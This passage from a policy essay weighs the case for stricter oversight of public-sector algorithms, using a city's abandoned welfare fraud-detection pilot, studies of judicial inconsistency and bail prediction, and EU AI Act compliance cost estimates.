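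In the first tests, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality more often than others. The developers adjusted the weight of cases in the training data, which largely removed the difference. In 2023 the city ran a three-month pilot on about 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned the model that November.

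The city's Participation Council, which included welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check from early on, but the city went ahead with the pilot. The city later ended the project because of the pilot's results, so the people with the most at stake were heard but had no real power over it. Yet many cities would have bought a finished product without testing it. This city's pilot produced the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce before they adopt an algorithm, and the city acted on it.

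Giving claimants a veto would go too far, because other residents pay for the subsidies and elect the council, and some people would reject any check on their income. A fairer arrangement would require the city to answer claimants' objections in writing and to publish, before a pilot starts, which results would end it. For example, the city might commit to dropping its model if it wrongly flagged any group one and a half times as often as another. An ombudsman or a tenants' union could then hold the city to that commitment.

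### Whether all this costs more than it protects

Critics can reply that nobody demands anything like this of human officials. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, given how opaque human reasoning is. Human decisions can also be inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, found that a Colombian asylum seeker in Miami's immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another.

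If a model would do better, delaying it also harms people. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, used New York City arrest records to simulate bail decisions and estimated that following an algorithm's predictions could have cut the number of people in jail before trial by up to 42 per cent without increasing crime. Real gains can be smaller than simulated ones. Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky after a 2011 law made judges consider risk scores. She found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

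A higher standard for AI makes some sense because of scale. A careless officer may get a few hundred claims wrong, while a faulty model can repeat one mistake across all 10,000. But people wrote the all-or-nothing rule, and it also did damage on a huge scale. The demands should therefore depend on how many people a decision rule affects and how badly it can hurt them, whether or not software applies it. Comparing outcomes would be as useful for the Miami judges as for any model.

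The cost seems manageable, though official estimates may be too low. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its proposed AI Act would cost a supplier about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for verification. It estimated that human oversight would cost the user €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The city would probably need to spend more, because properly checking the 1,000 flagged claims would cost about 16,700, at 20 minutes a claim and 50 an hour for an officer.

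By comparison, the 176 people whose subsidies the officers wrongly stopped lose a total of 105,600 every month. If proper checks saved only 28 of them from losing one month's subsidy, the benefit to those people would exceed the cost of the checks. A finance director could still honestly report that the checks were a net expense for the city, because the city pays for them and saves money whenever it wrongly stops a claim.

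Compensation can be wasteful as well. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports the newspaper *NRC*'s finding that the Dutch finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims of the childcare-benefits scandal. Each received €30,000 or more, at least €600 million in total. The mistake also delayed help for the real victims. Staff had warned about it several times, but senior officials and politicians ignored them.
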